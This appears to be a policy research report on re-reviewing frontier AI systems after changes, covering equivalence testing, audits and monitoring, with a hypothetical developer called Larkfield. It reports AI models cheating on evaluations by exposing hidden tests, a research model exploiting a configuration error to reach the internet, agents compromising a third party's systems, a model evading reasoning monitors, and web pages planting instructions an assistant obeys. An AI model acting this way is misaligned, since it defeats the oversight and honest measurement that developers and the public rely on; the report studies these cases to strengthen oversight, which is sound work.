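*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models for equivalence on 635 shared items, using a 5-point margin fixed in advance. GPT-5.3-chat with some added software counted as equivalent to GPT-5.2 but not to Claude Opus 4.6, which would have required a 7-point margin. The best result for GPT-4.1 would have required a 12-point margin. Each system answered each item only once, so the intervals don't include variation between attempts.

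All these numbers hold only if the tasks are independent. Test writers often produce several questions from one passage or translate one question into several languages, and a model that gets one right will tend to get the others right. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. A developer would need about nine times as many tasks to compensate, so Larkfield learns much less from 620 variations on 60 basic attacks than it would from 620 independent tasks.

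Realistic tests of dangerous abilities also tend to be small, because each task can take weeks to write and hours to run. METR used 170 tasks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With 170 shared tasks and one attempt at each, Larkfield could expect to support a margin of 9 or 10 points.

### The reviewed baseline

Suppose Larkfield releases six updates in a year and each adds 4 points. If the rule compares each version with its predecessor and requires a full review only when the measured gain is at least 5 points, none of the six triggers one. By December the model solves 76% of the tasks, up from 52%. If Larkfield instead compares each version with the last version that was fully reviewed, the second update triggers a review because the total gain has reached 8 points.

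Proper equivalence testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With 1,240 tasks per version, an update that truly adds 4 points has only about a one-in-eight chance of passing. But an update that adds 1 point passes almost two times in three, and a company that updates its model every two weeks can release many of these.

Medical researchers call the same problem "biocreep". *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with a chain of four trials in which each new treatment falls another 10% short of the original. If each trial compares the new treatment only with the last one accepted, doctors can end up using a treatment that is 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the evidence that the first treatment worked.

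The baseline is only useful if the original review was good. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* notes that showing two poorly studied treatments to be equivalent adds little knowledge. Similarly, if a new version matches a badly tested baseline, the conclusion that it is safe is as doubtful as it was for the baseline.

Larkfield also has to keep the baseline able to run, with its original weights, tools and settings, so that it can repeat the comparison. A model retrained from the same instructions could perform differently. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained small and medium-sized language models repeatedly, changing only the random seed. In one setup, about one run in five fell below the required performance, and several of the failures did little better than guessing. An equivalence result therefore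 applies only to the exact version tested, and a model that the company retrains each month needs a new test each month.

### Errors that more tasks don't fix

A larger sample narrows the interval around whatever the test measures. If the test measures the wrong thing, a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

Weak elicitation is the most obvious reason a comparison between versions can miss a material change. Suppose Larkfield tested its model in January with a plain scaffold, and the model scored 52%. In June someone writes a better scaffold, and both the baseline and the new version score 70% with it. The comparison correctly shows that the update added no gain, but the January conclusion described a system that solved about half the tasks, and customers now have one that solves 70%. Larkfield needs to compare the versions under identical conditions to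 isolate the effect of the update, and to compare the best score it can now get with the score in its last safety conclusion.

Outside testers often depend on the developer to share techniques that improve a model's performance. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR did not verify that statement.

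A saturated test, on which both versions score close to the maximum, is even more misleading when used to show that the versions are equivalent than when used to show that they differ. *Through the looking glass* explains that if a drug trial can't distinguish a good drug from a useless one, a company can't use it to prove its drug superior but may still be able to use it to prove the drug no worse. An easy test also needs a smaller sample to show that nothing has changed, even though it is less informative. *artbin*, a program for planning trials, calculates that a trial needs only 457 subjects per group when the success rate is around 90%, compared with about 1,240 when it is near 50%.

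Larkfield can check for this by including a system it knows is better or worse. If the test can't tell that system from the baseline, a finding of no change is uninformative. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, similarly fine-tunes models on known proportions of harmful advice and checks whether the test detects the change. Kaplan also compares a model with itself, which should give a difference of zero. If it doesn't, something other than the model has changed, or the test is noisier than its users think.

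Contamination, the presence of test tasks in a model's training data, can hide a gain as well as exaggerate one. If only the baseline was trained on the tasks, its score is too high and the new version's improvement looks too small. Testing both versions on fresh tasks helps.

Test conditions can change unintentionally. Kaplan's study, which is about behaviour rather than capability, shows how much one setting can matter. When a small open model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked normal even after training on a data set that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tested the model only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have missed this change and might later have exposed it by turning reasoning off to save money.

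Some errors affect both versions equally and largely cancel out when the two are compared. METR found seven faulty tasks in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and removing them raised the estimate of the model's ability by 28%. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5 rose by about the same proportion, so the relative difference between the two barely changed. However, the correction moved the new model's estimate closer to any fixed danger threshold.

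Finally, a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

### Cheating and the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring decisions can affect a result more than sampling error does. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that estimated its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its usual scaffold. On one task it put code in trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

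METR had to decide what to do with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the first interval is only eight times its lower end. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, by the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic. If cheating counts as success, Sol could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Anyone comparing Sol with a baseline of about 12 hours could therefore use the same test runs to report either no gain or a gain of more than twentyfold.

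METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and based this on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

The same choice had made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting its cheating as success raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions. A scoring rule that hardly matters for one model can determine the result for a later one, so a developer should fix the rule in advance and report how the result changes under the alternatives.

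How to score cheating depends on the hazard. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether a model can do honest software work. If the question is whether the model can break into computers, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is close to the skill the reviewer is worried about, though it doesn't show that the model could have completed the original task.

### False alarms and missed changes

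Larkfield can make two mistakes. It can review a system that hasn't materially changed, or it can fail to review one that has.

With 1,240 tasks per version, an unchanged system fails the equivalence test one time in five. A system whose true gain is 5 points passes one time in twenty, and one whose true gain is 8 points passes less than one time in a thousand. If Larkfield wants fewer false alarms without more tasks, it has to accept more missed changes or a wider margin.

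The chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of hazards a company tests for. If Larkfield runs ten independent tests with 80% power each, an unchanged system passes all ten 11% of the time. For an unchanged system to pass all ten 80% of the time, Larkfield would need almost 2,700 tasks per version for each hazard.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends accounting for multiple comparisons when ranking models, which statisticians usually do by requiring stronger evidence for each one. If only a significant gain triggers a review, this correction would reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a dangerous improvement in one of the ten areas. Averaging the ten scores isn't a good alternative, because the average can hide a large gain in one area. Similarly, Kaplan's first trial run showed clear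 shifts in two kinds of behaviour but none in the overall score across seven.

The balance between false alarms and missed changes should depend on how much harm each does. A false alarm costs money and may delay an update, which is a safety problem if the update fixes a flaw. For the hazards that the frontier laws cover, a missed change could contribute to a disaster, so a 20% rate of false alarms seems tolerable. A developer could also respond to a failed test by running more tasks before it starts a full review. It would have to set the number of extra rounds beforehand and adjust the error rate for them, since a developer that keeps adding tasks until it passes will pass too often.

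Choi and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a training setup should state the required performance and the tolerated failure rate, and name the people who chose them. The same disclosure would be appropriate for a capability margin, because choosing 5 points or 5% is a judgement about acceptable risk.

### An illustrative two-part rule

The following rule is only an illustration. No law contains it, and its two figures don't come from evidence about harm. For each hazard, Larkfield may keep relying on its last full review only if it can show both of these:

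- **Margin.** The gain over the reviewed baseline is less than 5 points, even at the upper end of the 90% interval.
- **Buffer.** The new version's score is at least 10 points below the level that calls for stronger safeguards, again at the upper end of the 90% interval.

The buffer allows for later gains, as Davidson and colleagues suggest. The rule covers only capability, so a separate trigger would have to cover filter replacements.

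Larkfield's threshold for network attacks is 50%, so the buffer begins at 40%. Both versions attempt the same 1,240 tasks, and the intervals below assume the typical reduction in uncertainty that Wang reports for comparisons on shared tasks.

In one case, an update raises the success rate from 10% to 22%. The interval for the gain reaches about 14 points, so the update fails the margin test and Larkfield has to do a review. The interval for the score reaches only 24%, well short of the buffer, so Larkfield is nowhere near needing stronger safeguards. Its engineers might reasonably call the review a false alarm, although the success rate has more than doubled and the last safety conclusion may have relied on the model failing nine times out of ten.

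In the other case, the baseline scores 37% and the update 38%. The gain is at most about 3 points, so the update passes the margin test. However, the interval for the update's score reaches just over 40%, which is inside the buffer, so Larkfield has to do a review even though the gain may not be real. The baseline's interval ended just outside the buffer, at slightly over 39%. Unless a later version scores lower, every further update will fail the buffer test too, so Larkfield will have to review each one or put the stronger safeguards in place early.

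## What would a review after a change involve, and would a yearly review still be needed?

A test margin helps only after someone notices that a system has changed, and the company must still decide what customers may use while it investigates. No frontier law sets out the whole process, so the ten steps below are an illustration built from real rules. Running light tests before full ones comes from METR's template, the list of assumptions from the EU Code, and the personal signature from SB 1047.

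| Step | Input | Output | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the change | a proposal to alter the weights, tools, scaffold, settings, safeguards or access | a dated entry naming the version to be replaced | the engineer or product manager who wants the change |
| 2. Screen it | the entry and the assumptions behind the last safety conclusion | the assumptions that the change breaks or puts in doubt, or a written reason to stop here | a reviewer outside the product team |
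| 3. Run short tests | the doubtful assumptions, the reviewed baseline and the new version | differences in scores and any unexpected behaviour | the evaluation team |
| 4. Decide on a full evaluation | the short results and a margin fixed beforehand | a decision for each hazard, and a full evaluation where needed | the head of evaluation |
| 5. Revise the safety case | the evaluation results | new text for the affected arguments, with the old text kept | the safety case's owner |
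| 6. Recheck safeguards | the revised argument | the measured performance of each safeguard in the new configuration | the safeguards team |
| 7. Decide | the revised case and any dissent | approval, approval with limits, or refusal | a senior executive who does not run the product |
| 8. Notify | the decision and a list of legal duties | reports to regulators, the auditor and customers | the compliance officer |
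| 9. Sign | the complete file | a statement that the conclusion applies to this exact version | the chief technology officer |
| 10. Keep a way back | the previous version with its tools and settings | a rehearsed procedure for restoring it | the head of operations |

The reviewer in the second step should come from outside the product team, because a product manager with a launch date will tend to find that nothing important has changed. Most changes should need no review beyond this step. For example, new colours in the chat window don't break any assumption, and the reviewer can say so in a sentence, but it has to be in writing so that others can check the decision later.

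Rollback comes last in the table, but it has to work before the release. During a review, customers keep using the reviewed baseline. The new version runs only in an isolated test environment, and staff don't use it for ordinary work, because a capable model can do damage inside a company before it is released to customers.

### A coding assistant goes online

Larkfield's coding assistant already writes and runs code for hours without supervision, inside a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) with no internet connection. On 2 March a product manager logs a proposal to give the assistant internet access, without changing the model's weights, so that it can download software libraries and read documentation while the customer is away.

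A reviewer on the safety team compares the proposal with three assumptions in the last safety case:

- "The assistant can't reach computers outside its sandbox" becomes false.
- "Only the customer gives the assistant instructions" becomes doubtful, because a web page can contain hidden text that the assistant obeys.
- "The output filter stops dangerous biology answers" looks safe at first. But the filter checks only what the assistant shows the customer, and an online assistant could also post text to a website.

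The evaluation team then spends two days on short tests. It uses a stored copy of several thousand web pages on an isolated network, because an assistant that misbehaves on the real internet could damage other people's computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that agents running a cyber evaluation did compromise a third party's systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident.

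In the tests, the assistant's success rate on hacking exercises rises from 30% to 42%, mostly because it can look things up. It also obeys a planted instruction in 3 runs out of 200. The 12-point gain is well above Larkfield's 5-point margin, so on 6 March the head of evaluation orders a full evaluation of cyberattacks and unauthorised actions. For biology, she asks only for a check of what the filter covers.

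The full evaluation takes four weeks and includes outside testers. With the best scaffold they can build, the assistant completes 46% of the exercises. That is inside the buffer below Larkfield's 50% threshold, so the company can't release this version without stronger safeguards. The product team proposes a narrower version that can only download, and only from 60 approved sites. That version scores 33% on 400 exercises, and the upper end of the interval is below 37%.

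The safety case's owner replaces the assumption about the sealed sandbox with one about the approved sites. Meanwhile, the safeguards team extends the filter to cover outgoing web requests and tests the monitor, which is supposed to pause suspicious sessions. Engineers had tuned the monitor on offline work, and it misses 12% of 1,000 staged misbehaving sessions, above the old safety case's limit of 5%. After adjustment, it misses 3%. The adjustment is also a change, so it gets its own log entry.

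On 17 April the responsible executive approves the narrow version for business customers and refuses the open-web version. The compliance officer finishes the updated Model Report that the EU Code requires before release, checks the change against Larkfield's own criterion for a Californian transparency report, and informs the auditor. The chief technology officer signs a statement naming the exact configuration, which becomes the new reviewed baseline. Operations staff rehearse cutting the connection, find that sessions already under way stay online, and fix this before launch.

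The review took just over six weeks, and customers had the offline assistant throughout. A company could probably do it faster, but the full evaluation took most of the time, and Larkfield would have avoided it by proposing the narrow version first. Requiring product teams to read the list of assumptions before designing a feature might therefore save more time than hurrying the testers.

### Triggers that nobody planned

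A company can delay a planned change until the review is finished. When something unplanned triggers the review, the system is already running, so the company has to decide whether to restrict it temporarily before knowing whether it is safe.

The clearest case is an incident, when somebody on duty needs the authority to stop the system without calling a meeting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for its own research. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI later built a control that stops further model output in a research workload within 35 seconds of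 a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policies.

A company can also withdraw a model altogether. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face incident.

New attack methods change the risk from a system even when the system itself stays the same. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give an example from Anthropic in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. In August 2025 the company described cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the attackers used AI for 80 to 90% of the work. A safety case written that summer would have been out of date by autumn if it relied on attackers having to supervise every step.

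For emerging risks of this kind, Gomez and colleagues suggest unscheduled reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That timescale seems reasonable for finding out what went wrong and whether the repair works, but it is far too slow for the first response to a new jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals), so a company would need a temporary filter or restriction in the meantime.

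Outsiders may also discover something about an old model, such as a scaffold that brings out abilities the original testers missed. The company should then rerun the relevant tests on every affected version still on sale and compare the results with its last safety conclusion. The company can't restrict copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, but it can warn users and regulators and take the discovery into account before publishing another set of weights.

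Gradual drift has no obvious date on which to start a review. Suppose Larkfield's monitor stops 2 sessions in every 10,000 in January, and the rate grows by 10% a month. No single month looks alarming, but after a year the rate is above 6 in 10,000. If Larkfield decides in advance to investigate once the rate is double January's, it will start after eight months. The increase might come from attackers, new customers with unusual work or a more sensitive monitor, so the doubling is only a reason to investigate.

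### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI restricted work involving its flagship model, Astra, while a safety question was still open. Astra was a new model that customers could not yet use, so this was not a review of a change to a deployed product, but the company faced many of the same decisions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at release once a model reaches the "Critical" level for a hazard. In cybersecurity, "Critical" broadly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

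| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | What could run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Astra work that met stricter security controls; the rest paused |
| 18 August | disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | smaller training runs and tests; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
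| 28 August | restarted the large run under new requirements | most training; some small experimental runs stayed on hold |
| 1 September | classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | preparations for release |
| 3 September | released Astra | general use with added monitoring; advanced cyber work initially only for a small group of testers |

OpenAI announced the restrictions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after staff concluded that they could no longer rule out the higher level and 25 days before the company said that Astra had reached it. A trigger worded as "cannot rule out" takes effect earlier than one that requires proof, but causes some false alarms.

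The pause was also partial. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then went through the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. When they moved Astra work to more secure environments, they started with safety and alignment research. This order is sensible because a review may stop some of the experiments needed to complete it.

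Two triggers, the Hugging Face incident and the capability finding, overlapped here, so it is hard to tell how much the finding changed by itself. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause mainly to the incident, in which Astra had no part. The finding of 7 August led OpenAI to add stricter controls and extend monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

The same document shows why a test score alone would have been weak grounds for the classification. Astra achieved a perfect score on one cyber benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also brought in expert assessors. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, the argument for release also depends on classifiers, account restrictions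 and monitoring.

One of those layers, monitoring of the model's visible reasoning, had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, says that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The company's other tests suggest that Astra is also less inclined to break rules. Still, anyone who reused the older model's monitoring results would have overestimated this safeguard.

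All of this evidence comes from the company that wanted to sell the model. Under the framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and the four August and September posts don't name the person who made each decision. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. That would give outsiders some insight into the findings, but no power to block the release.

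The new controls did not prevent another failure. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since added safety cases to its training process and accepts that this slows releases. In November it gave a later, specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

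### Certificates that expire when their assumptions fail

Some parts of an AI company change every few years and others every hour, so a single review frequency would suit few of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the frequency to the rate of change. Auditors would examine slow-moving areas, such as governance, safety culture and incident response, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover the fastest changes, such as those in settings, model behaviour and how people use the system.

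Their other proposal is a live certificate. It would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. The company would keep a current record of those conditions. When one changed materially, the certificate would automatically be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change.

A live certificate could have exposed Larkfield's switch to a cheaper filter. If the certificate had named the old filter as a condition, the September release would have broken that condition on the first day, whatever the engineers thought. If the new filter worked well, a reviewer might have restored the certificate within a week.

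The conditions would be difficult to write. If a certificate names every software component, a product that changes every two weeks will be under review almost permanently, and customers will learn to ignore the warning. Loose conditions would let material changes through without review, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer them. Brundage and colleagues want clear criteria for a material change and warn auditors against overreacting. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds, but Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification of an AI system, including how large a change in capability it would take.

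Brundage and colleagues associate automatic downgrading with one of the more demanding levels of audit, which they don't consider feasible yet. They think it might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment begins soon, but they say even that date is uncertain. Existing practice in other fields offers partial models. Certified organisations in information security have to maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change has to apply to amend its certificate.

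### How much can change between reviews?

Suppose the length of task that the best available models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every *d* months. Over an interval of *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
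| 6 months | 4.0-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 16-fold | 8.0-fold | 3.3-fold |

If the length of the tasks that the best models can do doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold between yearly reviews, for example from 12 hours to 96 hours, which is more than two working weeks. To keep the growth between reviews below 1.5-fold, a regulator would have to require a review about every 2.3 months (4 × log₂(1.5)).

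These figures describe growth across successive frontier models. If Larkfield keeps the same weights, tools and settings for its January model, the passage of a year is no reason to expect that model to do longer tasks, let alone tasks eight times as long. The risk may still rise because customers write better scaffolds or attackers have better tools, but the doubling rate doesn't measure that.

The calculation therefore matters most for companies that keep replacing their best model. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly review covers three or four generations, each able to do tasks nearly twice as long as the one before. Unlike a fixed schedule, a review of each release automatically keeps up with these changes, however fast the models improve.

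If a change that a company fails to notice is equally likely to happen on any day of the year, the change will run for half the review interval on average before the next review begins. That average is six months with yearly reviews and three months with half-yearly ones, so a second review each year shortens it by three months. Going from quarterly to monthly reviews adds eight reviews a year but shortens it by only one month. This favours doing full periodic reviews at a modest frequency, with cheap automated checks in between.

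### What only a periodic review finds

A yearly review would still be needed, mainly because even a good post-change procedure would miss any change that nobody logged.

Even a careful company is likely to miss a trigger. Suppose Larkfield makes 20 material changes in a year and its staff have a 95% chance of recognising each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A periodic reviewer can look for unlogged changes by comparing the change log with records that the safety team doesn't control, such as the software deployment history.

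Small changes can also add up in ways that test scores don't measure. After its launch, Larkfield's online assistant has 60 approved websites. Staff add five more a week at customers' request, each after a quick and reasonable check. By the following spring the list has 320 entries, including several forums where anyone can post. The safety case still refers to a short list of trusted sites. That description is now wrong, but the screening step didn't catch it because no single addition made it wrong.

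Procedures also decay while the system stays the same. The person who receives the monitor's alerts at night may have left, or nobody may have rehearsed the rollback since the launch. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and such growth brings in teams that have never used the existing procedures. They also cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had a large data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and incident policies, but investigators found that it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

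The paper recommends yearly cycles for governance and stable controls because findings about them stay valid longest, while findings about a model's dangerous abilities and refusals go out of date fastest. Repeating every capability test in the yearly review would therefore be a mistake. If a model hasn't changed, reviewers could first check whether the old tests are still good enough and redo only those for which better methods now exist. The EU Code's six-monthly reports follow a similar logic by exempting unchanged models, though the exemption relies on the company's own finding that nothing has changed.

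### The burden

Companies object to these reviews mainly because they cost money, they can delay urgent fixes, and there are not enough people to do them.

Brundage and colleagues give rough, highly uncertain cost estimates. An outside audit lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one over several months $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised verification could cost several million dollars a year. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the state laws, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. The burden would be heavier for a small company, which is one reason to limit the duty to large developers.

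The auditor's fee leaves out much of the cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, and says securing its research environments caused great expense and delay. Safeguards like these could easily cost more than the paperwork. But a company with a Critical model would need them under its own policy anyway, so not all of their cost should be attributed to the review.

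Estimates of compliance costs elsewhere vary widely. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate that compliance with the EU's AI Act can make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. The 17% figure covers the Act's other requirements too, so it is a poor guide to what a recurring review would add.

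Reviews also take time from the people who do safety work. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue", in which frequent interviews and requests for documents wear teams down. They would reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for the highest-risk areas, or for the period after a serious incident. A company could also reuse evidence from a post-change review in the yearly one, if the yearly reviewer can test whether it is sound.

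Delay is a more serious objection when the change is a repair. If Larkfield discovers a jailbreak, it should not have to wait six weeks for testers to evaluate the fix before deploying it. Required assessments can take years. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report that put the average American environmental impact statement at 1,675 days.

The usual answer is a faster review for urgent fixes. Larkfield could switch off a tool or tighten a filter immediately and finish the paperwork within, say, ten working days. Retraining needs more caution, because teaching a model to resist one jailbreak may make it more vulnerable to another. Before releasing the retrained model, the team can run regression tests, which repeat old tests to see whether earlier faults have returned. OpenAI did this with known jailbreaks before it released Astra. Rolling back to the previous version isn't automatically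 safe either, since that version may contain the vulnerability that the update fixed.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to answer. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, and many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they might have to examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. If every large developer wanted several outside teams throughout the year, most would probably turn to the same few groups.

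Companies can reserve scarce specialists for the steps that need them. In Larkfield's review, employees did the logging, screening and short tests, and outside specialists joined only for the full evaluation. This lets the same specialists cover more reviews, but the company decides whether to call them in. An outside reviewer would at least have to check some of the changes for which the company didn't.

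### Could software do the checking?

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, agree that AI could make much of this work cheaper. Future systems could run evaluations, compile transparency reports, monitor for incidents and notify regulators. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI tools had brought the cost of complying below a set level.

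This would protect small developers from an expensive rule that came too early. But the public would go without the rule's protection in the meantime, and dangerous abilities might arrive before cheap compliance tools do. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect some costs to remain after automation. Software could draft Larkfield's revised safety case in minutes, but the outside testers would still need to test the assistant, and the executive would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

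Marino and Lane go further and argue that manual compliance can't keep up however much is spent on it, because a system will probably have changed again before people finish assessing it. They propose a program in which an "Inspector" continuously checks whether a system complies with the law and a "Mechanic" fixes any problems the Inspector finds.

The screening step looks especially suitable for this. Suppose Larkfield makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 20 are material. A checker that flags 90% of the material changes and 5% of the others would pass 67 changes to the human reviewers, 18 of them material. The checker would reduce their workload by 93% but miss two material changes, which the periodic review would have to find.

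Marino and Lane consider a false finding of compliance the most serious error, because nobody repairs a fault the Inspector has missed. To avoid it, the program needs complete, current and verifiable information about the system. Some of that information comes from suppliers whom the company can't simply trust, and how to verify it without direct access is still an open research problem. Checks that rely on reading a model's reasoning are also harder with Astra, because its reasoning is less revealing.

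The Mechanic would itself create review work. Marino and Lane want it to be able to retrain models, filter data and produce a system ready for automatic release. Each repair would change the reviewed baseline, and some of those changes would be material. Unless the Mechanic also recorded its repairs in the change log and waited for the screening step, Larkfield could end up with a system that had passed every automated check but that no person had reviewed in its current form.

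## How would an auditor test the annual statement?

An auditor starts with the statement's wording, because nobody can test a sentence such as "Larkfield takes safety seriously". The example below is hypothetical, since none of the three state laws requires a company officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The signatory must explain how they checked, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have required. The statement covers 2028, when Larkfield, the invented developer, let its coding assistant download files from a list of approved websites.

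> 1. This statement covers 1 January to 31 December 2028.
> 2. It covers every frontier model that Larkfield trained, used internally or supplied to customers in that period. Annex A lists each one with its weights, tools, safeguards and settings.
> 3. Larkfield followed its frontier AI framework and the laws listed in Annex B, apart from the exception in clause 4.
> 4. Larkfield sent Illinois its second summary of risk from internal use nine days late.
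> 5. Larkfield made 1,000 changes to these systems. It classified 20 as material and reviewed them. It classified the other 980 as not material.
> 6. The current safety case applies to every configuration in use on 31 December.
> 7. The signatory read the documents in Annex C, questioned the staff named there, and knows of no other departure from the requirements.
>
> Signed on 19 January 2029 by the chief technology officer.

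| Claim | Evidence | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| the late summary (4) | dates on the documents | nearly everything |
| the complete list of models (2) | computing records, file storage, lists of who has access | omissions, but hardly ever that there are none |
| compliance (3) | records for each commitment | a lot where the commitment is specific, little where it is vague |
| the changes and their classification (5) | deployment history and a sample of entries | the number fairly well, the classification only in part |
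| the safety case still applies (6) | repeated tests and a check of each assumption | whether the evidence still supports the argument |
| the signatory's knowledge (7) | emails, meeting notes, interviews | what the officer received, but not what they believed |

A false statement can itself break the law. The Illinois General Assembly prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Clause 7 would matter in a dispute over a false statement because it records what the officer checked. The ban in the U.S. House of Representatives bill covers only knowing inaccuracies in transparency reports, so it wouldn't apply to the annual statement.

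### Looking for changes that nobody logged

Larkfield's auditor arrives in February 2029 and must first decide which systems to examine. The company suggests its best-known product, the coding assistant. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system "portfolio blindness". Developers also have research models, preview versions for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so the auditor asks for all of Annex A and chooses from it.

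Next, the auditor compares the change log with the software deployment history, which the safety team doesn't control. The history contains 1,018 releases and the log 1,000 entries. Most of the extra releases are rollbacks or spelling corrections. One is a new routing rule that sends long overnight sessions to a cheaper model behind an older output filter. Nobody logged this change, so nobody did the retest that Larkfield's framework requires.

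Computing records can reveal training that nobody logged. Suppose Larkfield's invoices show 200 million chip-hours for the year, while its records of training, testing and customer use account for 197 million. The gap is only 1.5%, but with the chips from the earlier example it is enough for

3 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 5 × 10^14 = 5.4 × 10^24 operations,

or more than 5% of an original training run of 10^26. The missing hours may be failed jobs or idle chips, so the auditor has to ask. A short fine-tuning run that strips out a model's refusals would be far too small to notice this way. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically difficult and expect less demanding audits to take the company's figures on trust.

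### What a sample is likely to miss

The log still contains 980 changes that Larkfield classified as not material, and the auditor has time to examine only some of them. Suppose *k* of them were in fact material. If the auditor draws *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the *k* is roughly

(1 − n/980)^k.

The table gives the exact values, which are slightly lower than the formula's in most cases.

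| Changes sampled | 1 misclassified | 3 misclassified | 5 misclassified | 10 misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 85% | 77% | 59% |
| 100 | 90% | 72% | 58% | 34% |
| 300 | 69% | 33% | 16% | 3% |

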